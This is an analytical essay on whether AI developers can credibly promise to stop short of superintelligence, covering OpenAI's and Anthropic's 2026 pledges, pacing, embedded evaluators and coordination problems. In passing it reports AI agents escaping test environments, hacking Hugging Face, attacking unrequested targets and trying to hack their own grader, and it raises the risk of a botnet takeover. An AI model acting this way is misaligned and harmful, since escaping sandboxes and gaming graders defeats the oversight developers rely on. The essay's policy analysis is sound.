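# Can an AI developer credibly commit to stopping short of superintelligence?

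## What is being promised, and what would make the promise credible

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. In its central sentence, quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Altman and Brockman added that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. A frontier lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

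They worry that good design may not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even a perfectly well-intentioned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. So they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, loosen those limits as safety methods improve, and show that safeguards are in place before passing each one. They want the limits to be shared so that a cautious company does not fall behind.

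As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stay under it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, concluded in a one-paragraph commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), that their whole text was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the limit would become real once somebody specified the missing details. But Downes is right about the practical effect for now, because nobody could show that a planned training run would break OpenAI's promise.

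### What counts as superintelligence

Part of the trouble is that "superintelligence" has no settled definition. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes it as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but there is no agreed test for it, so the description relies on another vague term. A later OpenAI text, quoted by europe.pub, instead makes the comparison with "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". That bar rises whenever AI assistants improve, because better assistants make the people using them more capable.

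Abilities also develop unevenly. A model could be far better than every living mathematician and still be poor at running a year-long project, and people could dispute whether it meets the standard of "nearly all intellectual work". Meanwhile, companies have started using "superintelligence" as a brand. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* lists a Microsoft team pursuing "humanist superintelligence", a Meta research arm renamed to emphasise superintelligence, and start-ups that offer a "safe" version.

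A developer could promise never to build superintelligence, build something very close to it, and deny that the word applies. To rule that out, a promise has to name a capability ceiling, a level of AI capability that the developer agrees not to exceed, either permanently or until some condition is met. OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

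### Where a developer could stop

A ceiling has to apply to a particular act, such as starting a training run or selling a product. Developers make a frontier model in roughly four steps and could stop at any of them.

1. Pretraining. The developer starts with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and has it predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of data. After each batch of guesses an algorithm nudges the weights so that the guesses would have been slightly better. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki regards this as the source of a model's intelligence, which the later methods mostly "harness" (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, sets out the argument). If a developer does not start the run, there is no new model to steal, misuse or lose control of.
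2. Reinforcement learning. The model now attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A scoring system grades the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. More of this can make the same pretrained model considerably more capable, so a company that capped only its pretraining could go on climbing.
3. Internal use. Staff test the model and put it to work, including on the code and experiments for its successor. If models come to do nearly all of that work, the result is recursive self-improvement: AI systems that build more capable successors with little or no human help. A developer can stop here by keeping a finished model away from research on the next one.
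4. Release. Customers get access to the model, or the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

In practice the steps overlap. Staff test a model while it is still in training, and last year's model helps to build this year's. But the order still matters, because stopping gets harder as the work proceeds and because the release is the only step outsiders see directly. A company loses more by shelving a finished model it has already paid for than by cancelling a pretraining run that might not have produced a useful one.

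Danger can arise well before that. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, writes that AI models escaped the sealed environments where their makers were testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a frontier developer can halt work already under way, at least temporarily and after an alarming incident.

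### Four different promises

People often confuse promises that apply to different steps in developing a model. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced new restraints on 30 November, ABC News' headline focused on training (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), while Nolan's focused on release (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). A company can delay either one without delaying the other. There are at least four distinct promises.

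The strongest promise is never to cross a given ceiling. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes it in its recent statements. OpenAI's sentence contains the word "never", but it expresses only a preference for no superintelligence over uncontrolled superintelligence, so a company that believes it can keep control is free to build. Elsewhere in the statement, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which assumes that somebody builds it. OpenAI's plans also involve building more capable AI. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, the first of the company's three main goals includes "building an automated AI researcher".

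A developer can instead promise not to pass a limit until a condition is met. Pachocki's proposal has this form. In a passage reprinted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he asks developers to commit to common limits that they will not pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", for example a successor to the present tools for reading a model's written-out reasoning. The if-then commitment is an older and more general version. As a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment explains, the developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or development if they are not.

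It matters a great deal whether a developer must stop by default or may continue by default. Under Pachocki's scheme, work stops at the line until there is evidence of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered something close to the reverse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Work therefore continues until Anthropic changes its mind, and only Anthropic judges whether it has. However, Amodei does not make his stop depend on what rivals do, whereas Pachocki is describing an industry standard, and nothing in Pachocki's proposal commits OpenAI to halt alone if other developers decline to.

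Pacing means that a developer promises to slow its gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, with no fixed end point. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the one just quoted, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". OpenAI's leaders floated a similar idea in 2023, a cap on how much frontier capability could grow per year. In November, Anthropic announced a form of pacing with specific dates. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving from teams that advance capability to projects such as alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue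 the aims its makers intend. Models already on sale will stay on sale. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*. These restraints are real and unusually specific, but Anthropic could keep to all of them and still reach any level of capability a few weeks later than it otherwise would.

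The last promise is to withhold release while development continues. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives a clear example when it says that "no one should deploy" superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Deploying a system means putting it into use, and a company can train and study one for a long time before doing that. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, OpenAI's safety framework as it stood in 2024 allowed the company to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, but it could continue developing models rated "high". This kind of promise protects the public from misuse by customers, but it offers much less protection against a model that escapes during testing or designs its successor.

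So neither company has promised to stop short of superintelligence in the plain sense of the words. They have offered a conditional ceiling, a slower pace, and restraint over deployment. Each of these still raises the question of whether the company would keep its word under pressure.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect will be kept even when breaking it becomes tempting. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves. Sincerity alone would not make this commitment credible, because of a problem economists call time inconsistency. A plan that is best today may not be best when it is time to carry it out, and anyone who foresees this will discount the plan in advance.

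The standard treatment is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. It concerns government economic policy, but the structure is general. A policymaker first announces what it will do later, and other people act on what they expect. Once they have acted, the policymaker already has whatever benefit the announcement brought. If it then chooses afresh, it has no reason to count that benefit, so it picks whatever suits it now. Kydland and Prescott showed that choosing afresh each time gives the best overall result only in special cases, such as when expectations don't affect what people do. Otherwise, a policymaker does better if it can bind itself to a rule.

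An everyday example is a teacher who announces a Friday test so that the class will study. By Friday morning the class has studied, and giving the test would only add an evening of marking, so it makes sense for the teacher to cancel. But pupils who know their teacher can work this out on Monday, so they don't study.

An AI developer gives up little by promising now to stop at a ceiling some way above today's models, and the promise may bring benefits at once: recruits who care about safety, less pressure for regulation, and perhaps rivals who slow down too. When the company reaches the ceiling, it already has those benefits. It also has the computers, the staff and a good idea of how to build the next model, and it may have a competitor a few months behind. Rivals can foresee this situation, and if they expect the company to break its promise, they have little reason to hold back in the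 meantime.

An AI developer will learn a lot after making its promise, unlike the teacher in the exam example, who learns nothing new between Monday and Friday. If the developer's safeguards have really improved, or the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked, going ahead is a reasonable response to evidence. Time inconsistency is the temptation to go ahead even when nothing relevant has changed. Outsiders will find the two very hard to tell apart, because a company that crosses its own line can nearly always say that it has learned something. This is the best argument for fixing the condition in advance, while the company does not yet know which answer it will want.

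### Four tests

Any promise of restraint by an AI developer, of whichever kind, can be put to four questions.

1. Is the promise clear? It should be possible to describe beforehand an act that would break it. Anthropic's 14 days pass easily. "Surrenders humanity's control" does not, because people could disagree about whether it had happened even after the event.
2. Would outsiders see a breach? They would notice a release within hours. They might never learn of a pretraining run, or of a model at work on its own successor. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and he calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.
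3. Would a breach cost more than it gains? This depends partly on the previous question, since a penalty counts only if somebody discovers the breach. If crossing the ceiling were worth $10 billion to a company and outsiders had an even chance of finding out, the penalty would have to be above $20 billion to deter it on money alone. The prize is likely to grow as models improve, so a penalty that is large enough this year may be too small later. Economists call an arrangement that raises this cost in advance, or takes away the option altogether, a commitment device.
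4. Can the promiser rewrite it? OpenAI's *Our principles* is candid here. The company expects to update its positions as it learns, and undertakes to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. Its reason is a fair one, that nobody can foresee how AI will develop, and a promise that no one could ever amend might turn out to be a foolish one. But notice of a change is a weak protection if the company can make the change by itself, on the day it wants to cross the line. What matters is whether anybody else has to agree.

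## The view that one company can hold itself back and bring others along

A company that can rewrite its own promise might still have good reasons to keep it. Amodei thinks Anthropic has such reasons and that its rivals can come to share them. He argues this in the two essays of September and November 2026, on the grounds that careful behaviour can benefit a company.

### How the race to the top works

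Amodei calls the process a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a careful practice, such as letting outsiders inspect its models, a few researchers with offers from several companies might choose Anthropic because of it. In the November essay, Amodei writes that he asks such recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the press. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

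Anthropic also hopes to influence the industry in ways that don't depend on recruits. Rivals can use the safety techniques it publishes, and its published risk analyses give the public more information for judging AI companies. Amodei insists that none of this means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

This is a partial answer to the problem of time inconsistency. Unlike the teacher with the Friday test, an AI company will still need its reputation next year, because it has to keep hiring and because researchers who joined for its caution can leave. Breaking a promise would damage that reputation, but only if the staff find out and mind the breach more than they like its effect on the value of their shares.

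The mechanism also works much better for some practices than for others. A rival can admit outside inspectors and still try to build the best model in the world, but it can't do that if it stops short of superintelligence. Many researchers and customers choose a company because its models are the most capable, and they might go elsewhere if it stopped improving them. So the rewards Amodei describes are likely to spread modest precautions but unlikely to spread a halt, and he doesn't claim they would spread one.

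### Slowing down, and promising to stop if necessary

Amodei wants more time. In the September essay, he argues that slowing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He says that studying them to learn about alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models are a "gold mine" for this research.

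Two developments convinced Amodei that developers now need the time that slowing down would give them. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more of the work of building the next generation. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, with aims no better than that one's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that with "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

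Amodei rejects a general halt for three reasons: he believes AI can be built safely, he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, and he considers its benefits great. He promises that "we would stop" if Anthropic lost the first belief, but the worry about authoritarian states would remain. If Anthropic lost confidence in safety while Chinese developers pressed on, somebody in the company would surely argue that a careful developer should keep developing AI. Taken literally, Amodei's promise rules that argument out, which makes it quite demanding. But he names no finding that would change his mind, so an employee who thought Anthropic should stop would have nothing specific to point to.

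Microsoft has promised a different kind of restraint. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that the company would build only bounded superintelligence. He described systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and stay within limits that people set. He ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity" with a high degree of autonomy. In a Bloomberg interview the following month, he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that could run away from its makers.

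A limit on the kind of system has a commercial advantage over a limit on capability, since Microsoft could sell a superhuman diagnostician without breaking its promise. But Suleyman wrote only that such systems "tend towards" the domain-specific, and he gave no test for when a collection of useful skills becomes a general intelligence. Microsoft would also be the judge of whether a system might run away. The promise covers only what Microsoft builds. When Suleyman made it, Microsoft owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it stood to profit from a more general system even if it never trained one.

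### What Anthropic did in autumn 2026

Anthropic has started to act on its stated intentions. The September essay sets out a three-step plan, and the company committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The second step needs agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian governments. A month after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

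The evaluators don't themselves slow anything down. Other measures do, and they apply to different steps in the making of a model:

- **Pretraining.** Amodei says that no security incident prompted the six-week delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.
- **Internal use.** The 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security staff may use the model during the wait. Separately, Anthropic held back one frontier model from full internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
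- **Release.** Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

The restraint on internal use is the most interesting for a company that may one day have to stop. Customers cannot see it, so Anthropic gets little credit for keeping it, and it slows the activity that could lead to recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait of 14 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen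 the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks of delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could give up about half of that lead. Investors did not seem worried, though. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and Nolan reports that its shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement.

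That rise mildly supports Amodei's theory, because it suggests that shareholders don't automatically punish caution and may even have welcomed it. They may also have expected the delay to make almost no difference to sales, in which case we can learn little from their reaction about how they would take a costly one. We can't tell which it was from one morning's trading. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments and does not present them as permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop any of them without breaking its word.

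### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The six-week delay amounts to a slowdown of only a few days because Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its research continues. Its staff can keep finding better training methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use them. The commercial cost is separate, since a model that reaches customers six weeks late loses six weeks of sales even if research hardly slows.

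Lifland expects more from the waiting period if the company maintains it throughout "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. He gives estimates for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
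|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. But Amodei's proposal would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might then improve its models in steps too small to trigger a wait, and the real delay would be shorter than the table shows.

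In Anthropic's defence, the estimates measure how much later a capability arrives, not how much safer it is by then. If the six weeks let Anthropic stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its next model, they are worth far more than 2 or 3 days. Lifland himself calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique before it matters more.

Still, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and even a 90-day wait under generous assumptions yields only about five months. Anthropic's steps can't supply the time he says alignment research needs unless other companies take them too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and would probably require an agreement with China.

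### Whether rivals have followed

The commitments seemed to spread quickly at first. Amodei published the September essay on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Agreeing in public is easy, so a better test is whether other companies accept embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge, including the employee-level access.

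On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, thought these were good choices and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. But his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's pilot, for example, puts a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and training data.

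It isn't clear how much credit Anthropic deserves for this. Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its programme as a way of meeting the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI may have been responding to the race to the top, to the government, or quite possibly to both.

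This dilution is to be expected if recruits are the ones enforcing the practice. A job candidate can easily learn that a company has embedded evaluators, but will struggle to learn which files those evaluators may open. A rival can therefore win back most of the candidates with a weaker version of the practice. Mowshowitz adds that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

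### The objection that leading speeds up the race

Anthropic influences its rivals most when it has the best models, so this strategy gives it a reason to stay ahead. Mowshowitz's main complaint, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that this induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade, because rivals reach superintelligence sooner and the precautions they copy don't work. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

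Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and Nolan reports that some of them blame it for pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei had conceded much of this in his November essay, before Mowshowitz wrote. He acknowledges "a real tension", because a leading company can pull others upward more forcefully "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage the tension, with many mistakes, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall. He says it has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when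 this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree partly about how risky AI would be today if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe. Amodei judges the company against that scenario, and he can always say that others would have raced anyway. But he admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz reasonably focuses on this, since it means Anthropic could drop back to second place and keep part of its influence. The case for leading then depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose, and neither man estimates this.

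## The view that companies can stop only together

If Anthropic stopped training new models, its rivals would carry on, some of its customers and researchers would move to them, and superintelligence would arrive slightly later from a company less inclined to stop. If that is right, a limit works only when every developer near the frontier accepts it. OpenAI's leaders have made the most specific proposal for such a limit, but senior people at several American companies share the worry about stopping alone.

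### What OpenAI proposes

Altman and Brockman write in their November statement that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In effect, they want companies to keep competing under a shared limit on how far they develop AI.

Constantin explains that the ceiling could rise with people's own abilities as well as with better safety methods. In effect, then, it limits the gap between AI and people. If better tools made human experts much more capable, AI could also improve without pulling further ahead of them. This makes some sense, because more capable people can probably supervise more capable machines. But AI companies sell many of those tools, so they would help raise their own ceiling.

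A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Pachocki had set a similar condition eight days earlier, on 22 November: common limits would hold until monitoring reached a concrete milestone. Researchers now monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. This is useful only while the chain of thought reflects what the model is really doing, so Pachocki wants a successor to this method. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would also agree on common ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted in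 The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

The idea has a precedent in *Our principles*, where OpenAI says it expects periods when it must "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI has invited Google, Anthropic and the others to negotiate, but it has not yet promised to stay below a named level for as long as they do.

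OpenAI did make one opening move to its own disadvantage. Pachocki published the company's perplexity scores, which he acknowledges give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. On 4 December, within 12 days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models. This is mildly encouraging, although publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

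### How the idea spread during 2026

Anthropic called for something similar before OpenAI did. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

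In late July, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US for a way to pace AI. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026), and a day later Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200. Senior figures also signed, including Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

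The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down, but didn't ask anybody to do so. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, put it more bluntly in a personal comment: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. OpenAI's November proposal is roughly a first attempt at this.

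In September, Pachocki published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He also hoped that voluntary slowing would become normal industry practice until shared safety standards existed, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *消息称OpenAI考虑放缓尖端AI开发 奥特曼希望其他公司也能跟进* (2026). Voluntary slowing matters because negotiations take time and somebody has to hold back while they go on.

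In the same week, Altman told a companywide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, possibly together with several other labs. He admitted that some companies might refuse, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Amodei's first essay appeared a few days later, and Altman publicly backed pacing that weekend. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepts that the shift towards safety will have downsides but thinks it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American developers. That month he also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin.

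At Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference, Altman said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki has taken the same position. This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies can stop only together. They can be reconciled if a company meets some minimum standard of safety regardless of its rivals, and needs their agreement only for limits that would make it lose its place at the frontier. But OpenAI hasn't said which precautions that minimum includes, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that every expensive precaution requires an agreement.

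### How a conditional promise works

The simplest version is "I will stay below the ceiling for as long as you do." This is easier to believe than an unconditional promise because it no longer binds the company if its rival goes above the ceiling, which is when the promise would become hard to keep.

Suppose a company reaches its ceiling and a rival goes past it. If the company has promised to stay there whatever its rivals do, it must give up customers and researchers for very little safety, because the rival is building the dangerous system anyway. Outsiders can see in advance that the company will probably give in. Under a conditional promise, the company has to stay there only while its rivals hold too, when it gives up much less by staying and does much more for safety.

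The condition also gives the rivals a reason to keep the agreement. A company that breaks it releases all the others and keeps its lead only until they catch up. The strength of this deterrent depends on how often the companies can respond to each other and how large a lead a single breach can produce.

Whether a conditional promise to stop is credible also depends on what the companies want. Axios describes their position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does. A company with those preferences would break the agreement even if it were certain that everyone else would keep it, because it would most like to be the only one with superintelligence. Its conditional promise would be worthless unless its rivals could punish it for cheating.

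The letter's signatories seem to assume a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, and each prefers half a stag to a whole hare caught alone. Either will still go after a hare if he suspects that the other is about to leave. Neither wants to cheat, so each needs only assurance that the other will stay. OpenAI claims a stag hunter's preferences when it says that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The claim may be true of the people who wrote it, but outsiders can't check, and a company that believes it can control superintelligence might come to prefer being the only one to have it.

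Even if every developer sincerely prefers to stop as long as the others do, the arrangement is fragile because one refusal releases everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the limit. The chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers (0.9²) and about 53% with six (0.9⁶), so the agreement quickly becomes less reliable as more developers join. A false suspicion can also end the agreement, because a company that wrongly believes another has secretly exceeded the limit will consider itself released.

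A better-drafted promise could hold even if some companies refused to sign. Companies could make their restraint depend on whether anyone is close to passing the ceiling rather than on whether everyone has signed. A developer whose models are years behind could then refuse without releasing the others from their promise, at least until it caught up. If it did pass the ceiling, the others could raise the ceiling slightly instead of abandoning it. But the least careful developer would then determine how fast the ceiling rises.

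A more cynical objection is that a company that expects at least one rival to refuse can make a conditional promise without giving anything up, and still get credit for offering. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who wrote in September of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI could answer this suspicion by making an offer that a rival could accept, with a numerical ceiling, a list of the companies that must join and a start date. Until it does, nobody can test whether it would keep its side of the deal.

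### Who would have to join

Anthropic is the most likely partner, since Amodei's plan includes an agreement among companies in democratic countries. But in his December reply, Kaplan raised two objections to OpenAI's terms that the companies would have to resolve. He pointed out that each developer measures perplexity on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. He also argued that if companies capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The companies could still reach a deal on better terms. The Rupture Brief adds that Kaplan brought up embedded evaluators, whereas neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for outside checks.

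Google has been supportive but vague. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI division, Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposals. He and Altman have called for a new international body to review frontier models and set standards, according to Phoenix (凤凰网)'s report on the staff letter, *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026). Google responded to the letter by saying it is committed to developing AI safely and reliably for the benefit of society, which it could say whether or not it intended to accept a ceiling.

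Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, also said on 12 September that he agreed with Amodei. His agreement matters somewhat because he competes directly with both Amodei and Altman. But OpenAI published its proposal ten weeks later, and a developer can support the general idea of pacing without accepting a limit on its own models.

Meta's scientists have been more forthcoming than the company. Zhao wrote beside his signature that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that responsibility should drive its development. Two other senior AI staff at Meta, Dawn Song and Summer Yue, also signed. But employees who sign a letter cannot commit their employer, and the Associated Press does not list Meta's chief executive among the leaders who agreed with Amodei in September.

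The Chinese developers are the hardest case. American officials tend to speak for them. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may be right, but he is predicting what a competitor would do, and a Chinese official could say the same about the Americans. A conditional offer to stop would test his prediction at fairly little risk, since it would lapse if Chinese developers turned it down.

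If they did turn it down, an American agreement might not last long. American developers already fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, as models with downloadable weights from China are closing the gap, Axios reports. Suppose the best Chinese developer were six months behind when all the American companies stopped. If it kept improving at the pace the Americans had set, it would catch up in six months. It could take longer, because following a leader is easier than advancing without one. Even so, the American companies would see their lead shrink every month, and each would wonder which of the others would abandon the agreement first. Open weights make this worse, because a developer that has published a model can't withdraw it later to join an agreement.

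### Whether rivals may legally agree

Even if every company were willing, an agreement to hold back their products might break the law. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making deals that hurt their customers, including deals to fix prices, sell less or make a worse product. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they could have built systems that did so.

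In the United States, the main antitrust rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court replied that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. This is a problem for AI developers, because the case for a joint limit is that competition pushes them to build dangerous systems too quickly.

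American courts allow many industry safety standards, such as those for electrical equipment, when the benefits to buyers outweigh the harm to competition. AI companies would no doubt present a capability ceiling as such a standard. But it would be an unusual one, because most safety standards specify how to make a product safely, while a ceiling would stop companies from making a better product for now.

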